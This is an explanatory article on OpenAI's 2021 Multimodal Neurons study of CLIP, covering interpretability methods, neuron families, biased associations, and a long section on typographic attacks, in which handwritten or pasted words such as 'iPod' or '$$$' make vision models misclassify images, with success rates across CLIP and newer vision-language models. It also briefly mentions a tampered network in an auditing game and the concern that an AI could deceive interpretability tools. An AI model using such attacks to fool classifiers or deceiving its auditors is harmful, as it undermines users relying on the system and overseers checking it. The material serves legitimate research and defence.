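# The 2021 "Multimodal Neurons" paper and OpenAI's Clarity team

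## The Clarity team and its circuits program before March 2021

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021) described units in an image-recognition model that respond to one concept, such as Spider-Man, whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The model was CLIP, which OpenAI had introduced in January 2021. The paper appeared on 4 March 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Most of its eight authors were current or former members of Clarity, the OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks under Chris Olah. The paper was the team's last large study, and its methods and one unsolved problem came from several years of work on older, simpler vision models.

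### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a single number, its activation. In the vision models that Clarity studied, a negative total becomes zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A neuron "fires" when the result is above zero. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In these models a neuron repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture, so a neuron that detects wheels also registers where the wheel is.

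A neural network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Because nobody chooses the weights, training produces a working network without an explanation of how it works. The team worked mostly on InceptionV1, a classifier with around 10,000 neurons that learned to name the contents of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), one of the team's articles, compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights in place of the machine instructions. A circuit is a group of neurons, and the weights between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. One InceptionV1 neuron, for instance, detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

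### Why start with vision models

Telling dog breeds apart has no obvious connection to the safety of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described the connection Olah saw in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the account was "pretty accurate".

Olah mainly hoped that interpretability would let developers audit a system before releasing it. They would inspect what it had learned, and if they found that it had picked up a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. The team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example by making it label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. According to evhub, auditing requires that the AI not be actively trying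 to deceive the tools.

Olah put less weight on three further benefits. Engineers who understood why a model works could design the next one deliberately, and would know more about how it fails. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, though this might only teach the model to look transparent. The most speculative was "microscope AI", Nick Cammarata's term for training a model to predict, never letting it act, and examining its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. Olah did not expect such models to compete well with systems that act.

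Olah thought people could in principle understand a large network in full by translating it into readable code, even if the code came out as long as the Linux kernel. Part of the evidence was that InceptionV1 is both stronger and easier to interpret than its predecessor, AlexNet. Olah guessed that models would keep getting clearer until about human-level performance, after which their concepts would become alien. In a review posted under evhub's account, Daniel Filan countered that concepts that look human from outside may still be hard to recover from the weights, and that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would probably not scale. Olah granted that the work might stall on larger or different models, but pointed out that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models at all. That is a fair point about past pessimism, but it doesn't answer Filan's doubt about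 scaling.

Another worry was that better understanding would help people build more powerful AI sooner. Olah accepted that it probably would, but bet that the gain in safety would be larger.

### Three claims from March 2020

The team set out its program on 10 March 2020 in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), which opened the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles on the internals of vision models. At the time, many researchers doubted that networks contain anything as tidy as an "ear detector" and suspected that they rely on texture and other local patterns. In response, *Zoom In* made three claims that it called deliberately speculative.

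The opening claim is that features are the fundamental units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, and a meaningful one corresponds to something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Mathematically, a feature is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron, and the team mostly worked with single neurons, but the definition also includes features spread across many neurons.

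The essay also claims that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can understand too. Its most striking example is a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, which has two mirrored pathways over several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could instead have used a cruder neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, snout and fur. Such claims are falsifiable, because a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

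The last claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four well-known architectures. They called this evidence "anecdotal". The program could continue without universality, but it would be less valuable because researchers would have to choose a few important models and study each from scratch.

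### The curve detectors

The team put the most work into a family of ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about what these neurons respond to, and the CLIP study reuses several of its methods.

In feature visualization, the researchers start with an image and let an optimizer change its pixels so that a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve. Because everything in the image is there to drive the neuron, this is evidence of causation and not only correlation. The researchers also collected dataset examples, the real images that activate a neuron most. These can mislead, since many of the top images for one curve neuron were clocks. So Cammarata also labelled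 more than 800 images by hand, sampled across the neuron's whole range of activation, without seeing the activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve in the right orientation. Weak firing was far more common and much less clearly tied to curves. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors, subtle curves and noise.

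The team also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The hardest test came on 30 January 2021, when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported in *Curve Circuits* that they had built curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand according to their theory of how the real ones work. Olah made the artificial network and Cammarata extended it. According to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, it has around 50,000 parameters, which were set without looking at the original weights. The handmade neurons responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

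This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about a picture, because a wrong theory of the circuit would be unlikely to yield weights that work. Unlike the original, the copy was not robust to colour and texture, so the theory had captured the core of the algorithm but missed some of what makes it useful on real photographs. The number 50,000 also overstates how much a person has to understand. The circuit repeats one design at many rotations, and the Alignment Newsletter estimated that this symmetry cuts that amount by a factor of about 50.

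The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, though *Curve Detectors* adds that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood probably had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

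### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called them polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to reading circuits. One example is a unit in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to a shape or texture they share. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

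The essay explained this as superposition. The car detector with the wheels and windows is dedicated to cars, but in the next layer the network spreads its signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has neurons if it tolerates a little interference. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, which keeps the interference small.

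On this account, networks use polysemantic neurons to save space, and further study of 4e:55 would not reveal a single meaning. The team hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with pure features or to train networks that do not mix features in the first place, but in March 2020 it had no method for doing either.

### How CLIP works

InceptionV1 learned from a fixed list of categories, while CLIP learned from captions. According to Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, CLIP trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text, by picking the right snippet for an image out of 32,768.

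The model has two parts, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. No one labels the objects in the images, so the model has to extract whatever helps match them with what people write about them, including celebrities, places, moods and any visible words.

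The same method allows zero-shot classification, sorting images into classes without any training on those classes. The user writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a piggy bank". CLIP embeds the image and all the captions, then picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. It can pick only one of the captions it is given, even if the image shows two things named in separate captions.

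CLIP's language side is a Transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. In the versions that Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined, the vision side is a convolutional network, broadly the same kind of model as InceptionV1, so the team could apply feature visualization and dataset examples to it. Goh and Michael Petrov also added CLIP to Microscope, OpenAI's online tool for browsing neurons.

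### Who was still there in March 2021

Olah, the team's leader, left OpenAI before the paper came out. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom it did not name. Commenters on a forum post from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, noted that Olah had announced his own departure on Twitter. 80,000 Hours says that Olah led the team until that December and then helped to start Anthropic, the new company.

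The affiliations and contributions that Goh and colleagues list do not support the summary people sometimes give, that "the Clarity team left for Anthropic".

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | Led the research; first found multimodal neurons; built tools to search for and visualize them |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Drew the comparison with neurons in the human brain; labelled over 1,500 images; wrote the emotion sections |
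| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | Investigated the attacks that use written words, and wrote that section |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | Found the Spider-Man neuron with Goh; collected dataset examples at scale |
| Alec Radford | OpenAI | Developed CLIP; first noticed that it was learning to read; suggested the attacks as a research direction |
| Shan Carter | Observable | Explored CLIP with Goh at the start; mapped its neurons; advised on visual design |
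| Ludwig Schubert | None given | Helped with general infrastructure |
| Chris Olah | None given | Mentored the others; shaped the framing; wrote the sections on neurons for world regions |

When *Multimodal Neurons* was published, five of the eight people who wrote it were still at OpenAI. Carter had moved to Observable, a data visualization company. Six people, all then at OpenAI, had written *Zoom In* a year earlier, and only Goh, Cammarata and Petrov were still there. The Clarity project was still active, and Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) introduced Goh on publication day as its lead researcher at OpenAI.

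The group published two much shorter Circuits articles within five weeks of the CLIP study. Olah and people who had stayed contributed to both. On 5 April, Voss and colleagues (2021) showed in *Branch Specialization* that when a layer is split into parallel branches, related neurons cluster in the same branch. In one InceptionV1 layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons. Three days later, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) described in *Weight Banding* horizontal stripes in the final-layer weights of common vision models. The stripes turned vertical when the researchers trained on images rotated by 90 degrees. Both articles examine the older classifiers for structure on a larger scale than single circuits.

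## What the paper found in CLIP's neurons

The Spider-Man neuron is unit 244 near the end of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. It fires for photographs and drawings of the hero, photographs of spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrasted it with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or written words.

"Multimodal Neurons" compares CLIP's neurons with those described in a 2005 Nature paper by Quiroga and colleagues, who had used electrodes to record single neurons in epilepsy patients. One neuron fired for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name, but not for other names.

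The likeness between CLIP's neurons and those in the brain is easy to overrate, and none of Goh and colleagues' measurements depends on it. In *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, Feucht and Bau (2024) point out that CLIP has to turn images into high-level concepts to match them with captions. Feucht found it surprising that some of these concepts sit in one neuron, but thought the comparison with the brain's "Halle Berry neuron" odd, partly because the brain result is itself contentious. Gabriel Kreiman, one of the scientists behind that result, now doubts that line of work. Goh and colleagues were also cautious about the old idea of a "grandmother neuron", a cell reserved for one person. Their Barack Obama neuron fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. They preferred to think of such neurons as the visual version of a topic.

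### How the researchers read a neuron

The study focuses on the roughly 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4's vision side. The researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest ones.

The researchers used feature visualization and dataset examples to get a first look at a neuron, as they had with InceptionV1. Because CLIP can recognize text in images, they also rendered English words as images, ran them through CLIP's vision model, and noted which words activated the neuron most.

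Ordinary feature visualization struggles with a neuron that responds to several kinds of image. It tends to draw them all at once, which gives nonsense, or to settle on one and hide the rest. Goh's remedy was faceted feature visualization, which steers the optimizer towards a theme such as faces, logos, text or architecture. The researchers first train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell images on the theme from ordinary photographs using the activations of an earlier layer. They then search for the image x that maximizes

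f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f converts that list into the activation of the chosen neuron, and w holds the probe's weights. The first term alone is ordinary feature visualization. In the second, the gradient ∇f measures how much the neuron's activation would rise if each earlier activation rose slightly, and ⊙ multiplies the gradient and g(x) entry by entry. The product is large where an earlier unit is active and raises the neuron's activation, and w then gives more weight to units associated with the theme. A simpler term, w · g(x), would increase the score for any face in the picture, even one that didn't affect the neuron, and it gave much worse images. The method is limited because the researcher picks the theme. A faceted image of a face shows which faces excite the neuron, but not how much of its activity comes from faces.

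The most careful method was the blind labelling that Cammarata had used on the curve detectors. For CLIP, the team divided a neuron's range of activation into equal bands, from strongest inhibition to strongest firing, and drew a fixed number of images from each band. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme bands. The plots show how often an image at a given activation belongs to a category. They are much less reliable for showing how often the neuron misses images in that category, because the missed images are hard to find among the huge number with activations near zero.

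### The neuron families and the sample of 50

The researchers sorted a selection of neurons into families by hand. Besides people, places and emotions, the families cover religions, brands, holidays, art styles, fictional worlds and periods of time. One neuron fires for the colour yellow and for pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon". Some neurons detect several copies of the same thing and distinguish how many there are. A few respond to spelling, including one for words ending in "-ing", even though the model can already connect many whole words with their meanings.

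A selection like this cannot show how common such neurons are, so Goh and colleagues also sampled 50 neurons from the last layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, nine (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and three (6%) uninterpretable so far. The paper's 95% interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, which is 1.96 standard errors of about 6 percentage points either side of 76%. The same sample is compatible with roughly 1% to 17% of the layer being uninterpretable.

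So these researchers would probably have found a meaning in most of the layer's neurons. The interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't cover earlier layers or possible bias among the judges, who had also built the tools and might have accepted loose meanings if they were hoping to find one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, sets a stricter test for polysemantic neurons, requiring that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and that changing those activations alter the model's behaviour for both. The 2021 sorting did not include this causal step.

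The 2021 paper's main finding was about neurons that each respond to a single concept, but later papers sometimes summarize it inaccurately. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with finding "multimodal polysemantic neurons", which do exist in CLIP but were a minority of the sample.

### Trump, East Africa and the world map

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They attributed this to how often he appeared in the training data, which OpenAI had collected in 2019, and how strongly people reacted to him. They labelled about 650 images to study the Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Neuron activations can reach such values because their distribution has far thicker tails than a bell curve. Images of associates such as Mike Pence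 and Steve Bannon activated the neuron less strongly.

During the labelling, the team also found, unexpectedly, that images about black and gay rights pushed this neuron's total well below zero. They could see this because they recorded each neuron's total before the network replaces negative values with zero. Only four images in the set were of that kind, so the researchers searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each. These images gave readings of roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The check was small but fair, because the researchers chose the images without checking the activations first.

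The East Africa neuron best shows why the images that activate a neuron most strongly aren't enough to understand it. Those images contain flags, country names and similar national symbols, which suggest a harmless geography detector. When the researchers labelled more than 400 images across the neuron's range of activations, they found that medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people pictured. They guessed that this was because ethnicity is weak evidence of a place but is present in every photograph of a person, while flags are strong evidence but rare.

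Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known faces, and many fire for the right part of an unlabelled world map. To count them, the researchers took the five words that activated each neuron most strongly. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five were explicitly geographic. Many others responded to words loosely connected to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, and including these raised the estimate to about 4%. A broader definition could give 8%. RN50x4 had three neurons for parts of Africa, about 4% of its regional neurons, though Africa has about 15% of the world's people.

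The researchers had to look up the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama, when it appeared in one feature visualization for southern Africa. This is a very modest example of "microscope AI".

### How neurons combine

Most concepts have no neuron of their own, so the model has to build them from several. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text by comparing their embeddings. Goh and colleagues simplified this by ignoring where things are in the picture, which gives

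score = (x_img · W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img lists the activations of the last-layer neurons, x_text is the text's embedding, W is a fixed matrix of learned weights, and the bars denote the lengths of the two lists. If the text is held constant, W x_text is simply a list of weights, one for each image neuron. Writing a caption therefore amounts to programming a new classifier, and anyone can read off which neurons it relies on. The formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the image's neurons when the text is fixed and linear in the text when the image is fixed, apart from the division by length.

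The team used this to study emotions. English has many more words for feelings than CLIP has emotion neurons. For each word, they wrote prompts such as "i am feeling bored", computed the weights and looked for a small set of neurons that set that feeling apart from the others. *Bored* was relaxed + grumpy, and *surprise* was celebration + shock. Because the formula is an approximation, the researchers tested it by artificially raising the activation of each emotion's top neuron, with a blank image as input, and confirming that the score for the emotion word went up. They also cleaned the lists by hand, so the published sums are tidier than what the model computes. Some of the associations are troubling. *Accepted* includes an LGBT neuron, *confident* includes one for overweight people and *pressured* includes one for Asian culture.

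To test ordinary object recognition, the researchers trained a sparse linear probe to classify ImageNet images using only about three neurons per class. The right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is poor for a modern classifier but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a few neurons evidently carry a lot of the information. Their arrangement also resembled a hierarchy, with one bird neuron counting towards eagles, magpies and storks, and one string-instrument neuron counting towards violins and banjos. ImageNet takes its classes from such a hierarchy, but no one had given that hierarchy to CLIP.

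### Missing, conjoined and biased concepts

CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood. OpenAI reported in the post accompanying the paper that the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron despite their best efforts. The city also did not seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city". Kahn took this to mean that CLIP had no neuron for those concepts either, which goes further than what OpenAI reported. OpenAI suspected that the information was in the activations in "a more exotic way", perhaps as a direction across many neurons. *Zoom In* had already allowed for features of that kind. The missing neuron is a serious limit on the whole approach, because even a complete list of neurons can leave out something that the model recognizes.

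Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. In InceptionV1, such neurons paired things with nothing in common, like cats and cars, but in CLIP the words for those things often look alike. One neuron fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. These neurons also respond to images connected with each meaning. Goh and colleagues called them "conjoined" and suggested that the overlap might be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or might be a form of superposition. They did not rule out coincidence, since some overlap could arise by chance among so many words.

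The researchers found biased associations both in single neurons and across a whole layer. One neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association was limited to that neuron, the researchers recorded the whole layer's activations for pictures of single words and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value they observed between "terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". OpenAI also disclosed an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

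Goh told Kahn there was "a lot of stereotyping in the model". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a fairly small number of extra training examples, designed to break a bad association, could correct it. "Multimodal Neurons" gave a more careful account of what a neuron for a sensitive topic implies. A neuron that detects hate speech, for example, might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. Auditors can use neurons like these to decide where to look, but to measure the harm they still have to test how the model uses them.

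### OpenAI Microscope

Readers could inspect the neurons themselves in Microscope. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) dates the tool's launch to April of that year, with eight vision models, though OpenAI's announcement gives eight in one place and nine in another. Schubert, Petrov and Carter were the tool's main contributors. Each neuron had its own link, so a researcher who claimed that a neuron detects cars could share the link and let others check. Producing the pictures for a model could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and Microscope saved other researchers from having to do this.

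With the CLIP paper, OpenAI added feature visualizations, dataset examples and text visualizations for every neuron in RN50x4 to Microscope. The launch announcement still linked to Microscope in August 2026, but the tool may no longer work. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last update to the code for the paper's diagrams to 21 March 2021. OpenAI also released the weights of RN50x4 and another CLIP model, RN101, which are a more durable resource for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

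### Later tests in other models

CLIP learns from images and text together, so we might expect it to form concepts that span both. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a harder case. Their captioning system joined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image model trained without any text. Only a single linear layer between the two was trained to connect them. The researchers scored each neuron in GPT-J by multiplying its activation by its estimated influence on a word in the caption.

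When the translated image entered GPT-J, its nearest vocabulary items matched the picture no better than random ones. Neurons deeper in the model linked the image to words. For example, one responds to horses in the image and promotes words like "horses" and "racing". Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of those in the relevant layers, reduced the probability of the caption word by 80% on average, while switching off the same number at random had little effect. This is causal evidence of a sort that the 2021 paper mostly lacked, but it comes from one system, and only half of the high-scoring neurons passed the test for promoting readable words. "Multimodal" also has a different meaning here, because these neurons turn images into text, whereas CLIP's vision side receives text only as part of a picture. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025)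 also uses the term differently from the 2021 paper, since it sorts neurons into visual, text and multimodal types in models that receive written text directly.

Later work on CLIP itself gives less support to studying neurons one at a time. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) examined versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer. Individual neurons in these versions have almost no direct effect on the output, and deleting one reveals little because others carry the same information. The researchers instead traced each neuron's effect through the attention layers after it. This indirect effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images and always pushed the output in roughly the same direction, which they could describe as a weighted list of words.

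The lists usually mixed different meanings. One neuron pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its top images contained boats and cars. To show that the mixtures matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used them to generate pictures with misleading extra objects. When CLIP had to choose between dog and deer, about 23% of the dog pictures fooled it, compared with 6% for the best alternative method. The rate was only 5% to 8% on four other pairs. The finding that most lists were mixed should not be compared directly with the 76% from 2021, because the networks and layers are different, and a method that describes a neuron with as many as 128 phrases is bound to find more meanings than a person looking for a theme.

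In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied the last layer of RN50x16 and RN50x64, larger relatives of the model in the 2021 paper. When they reduced each neuron's contribution to one direction, RN50x16's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 70.7% to 66.9%. They then split each contribution among the attention heads that carried it, which are parallel parts of the next layer. Using one direction for each pair of neuron and head kept accuracy at 70.7%. One pair, a butterfly neuron and a particular head, responded most to butterfly patterns on clothing. So a label like "butterfly" is a reasonable summary of such a neuron but leaves out distinctions that the model uses. Many of the pairs were still polysemantic.

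By 2026 researchers were changing the unit of study in different ways. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) divided neurons into subunits. They grouped the images that excite a neuron by which earlier units had activated it, then split its incoming weights among several subunits that sum exactly to the original neuron. In DINOv2, another vision model, this separated neurons with mixed meanings into more coherent parts without changing the model's output.

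Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to describe a transformer version of CLIP using 6,144 learned features instead of neurons. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten features that seemed most important with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, but didn't fall when they did the same to random features. In DINO, which learns from images without captions, the same intervention lowered accuracy less, from 76% to 62%.

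## Typographic attacks from 2021 to 2026

One photograph from the CLIP study shows an apple with a handwritten paper label that reads "iPod". CLIP correctly classifies the apple as a Granny Smith without the label, but as an iPod with near certainty when the label is on. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack.

### Why a word can override the picture

CLIP scores a label by adding up evidence from its last-layer neurons, so a neuron that fires for piggy banks raises the score for "piggy bank", whatever made it fire. OpenAI's example was a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers could make this neuron fire and get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding "$$$" to a photograph of the dog. Neurons for dogs may still be active, but the classifier returns only the highest-scoring label.

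Earlier attacks on image classifiers usually needed computation, either to find tiny changes to the pixels or to design a patterned sticker. A typographic attack needs only pen and paper, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model. The attack works only on models that respond to writing in images, and Goh and colleagues attributed that response to multimodal neurons.

The researchers also found attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. They came up with "trash" for the class "waste container", "meow" for "Siamese cat" and "$$$" for "piggy bank". None of these strings appears in the name of its class, so the attacks' success is some evidence for the explanation. A more direct test would be to switch off the finance neuron and see whether "$$$" still works.

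### How often the attack worked

To measure the success rate, the researchers used software to write the same text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. Without the text, the classifier had labelled 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. In one example, the word "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%.

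| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are for linear probes trained on CLIP's activations. Goh and colleagues reported a best rate of 97%, with around 7% of the pixels changed. Chelsea Voss tested the attacks on both linear probes and CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so the higher figure may come from the zero-shot test or from an attack using another word.

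The rates don't measure how well an average word works. The researchers picked some words by looking at neurons and found others, including "shark", by searching the ImageNet class names for short, effective ones. The attacks also used eight copies of a word, which are harder to miss than one note on an apple.

### Did CLIP mistake the apple for an iPod?

Rohin Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the apple example doesn't show that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. In the test, CLIP has to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, and no class describes an apple with a note on it. CLIP might represent both the apple and the note and still have to pick one. The writer Gwern Branwen went further, commenting that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible" and that reading the note was to CLIP's credit. Branwen linked to demonstrations in which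 better prompts made the effect much smaller. Shah concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When each sticker named the correct class, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. But Fort could change the answer to any other class with barely visible changes to the pixels. A new sticker then changed it back, and further pixel changes reversed it again, so the answer seemed to follow whichever change came last.

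After discussing the result with Shah, Fort tried changing only the pixels inside the sticker. The same amount of change often failed to produce the wrong class Fort was aiming for. In one typical case, it reduced the word's influence and raised the probability of the picture's real class, a bird. This supports Shah's view, because CLIP apparently still had evidence of the bird even when the word determined its answer. Fort's results look more like a model that weighs the word and the image at once than one that tends to "read first, look later", as Noever and Noever (2021) described CLIP in *Reading Isn't Believing*.

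The pixel attack is stronger, but Fort computed it from the model's own gradients, which an outsider with a marker pen cannot do.

Shah's objection is a good reason not to call the model stupid, but it is less helpful to someone who relies on a classifier that returns one label. Captions fix the problem only if the developer anticipates the note and writes a caption that covers it, and an attacker can choose the word after the developer has set the labels.

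### Handwritten notes and newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words or phrases, some relevant to driving, such as "no left turn". The researchers made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered and one with the word added digitally. They then had 99 CLIP-type models choose between two labels, the object and the written word.

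The handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text lowered it by 36. OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly. Accuracy for RN50x4, the main model in the 2021 study, fell from 98.19% to 32.90%, which is worse than guessing. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. Large CLIP-type models were no more resistant to the attacks than small ones.

The average also includes 13 models, trained on much less data, whose accuracy changed by less than two points. They recognized only 73% to 91% of the objects in the clean photographs, and presumably hadn't learned to read well enough for the notes to affect them. Some better models improved on CLIP. A version of SigLIP, a later model with a different training objective, still got 81% right with the notes present.

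Westerhoff and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions in words.

| Model | Clean photographs | With handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, on its own | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA 13B | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

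These models were asked "What entity is depicted in the image?" and given the object and the written word as the two options. This wording removes much of the ambiguity that Shah complained about, because a note that reads "taxi" doesn't depict a taxi. The smaller models still often answered incorrectly, and adding an instruction not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference. Other prompts might work better, since Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* that the text prompt influences which parts of an image the vision encoder attends to. They measured a performance loss of 42.07% in large vision-language models before applying their remedies.

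The LLaVA results also support part of Shah's argument. Every LLaVA model in the test uses the same CLIP encoder, which got only 34% right on its own, so the encoder must still pass on a lot of information about the object. A larger language model seems to make better use of it. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a more robust encoder, it was no better at resisting the notes.

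Vulnerability to typographic attacks had shrunk a great deal in the strongest general models by 2025, but it had not disappeared. It was still large in plain CLIP-type encoders, which many other systems use as a component. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are old by the standards of late 2026, and we can't infer from their scores how their successors would do.

Text can mislead a model without naming the wrong class, as "$$$" had already shown. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched for non-matching text and logos that mislead models. These worked on five datasets, and some combinations succeeded every time. The researchers traced the associations behind these attacks to the large amount of branding in web images. They attributed the older attacks, in which the text names the wrong class, to training captions that repeat the words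 visible in an image instead of describing what it shows. They found that curating the training data made little difference to such attacks. In the sticky-note test, by contrast, models with the same architecture but different training data scored from 68% to 92%. Some of those models also trained for much longer than others, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

### Switching off the heads that read

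In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that pass on information about written words. They studied versions whose image encoder is a transformer. Attention heads in these models copy information from different patches of the image into a summary token, which CLIP then compares with the captions. Using linear probes, they found that information about the object builds up gradually in this token across layers, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network.

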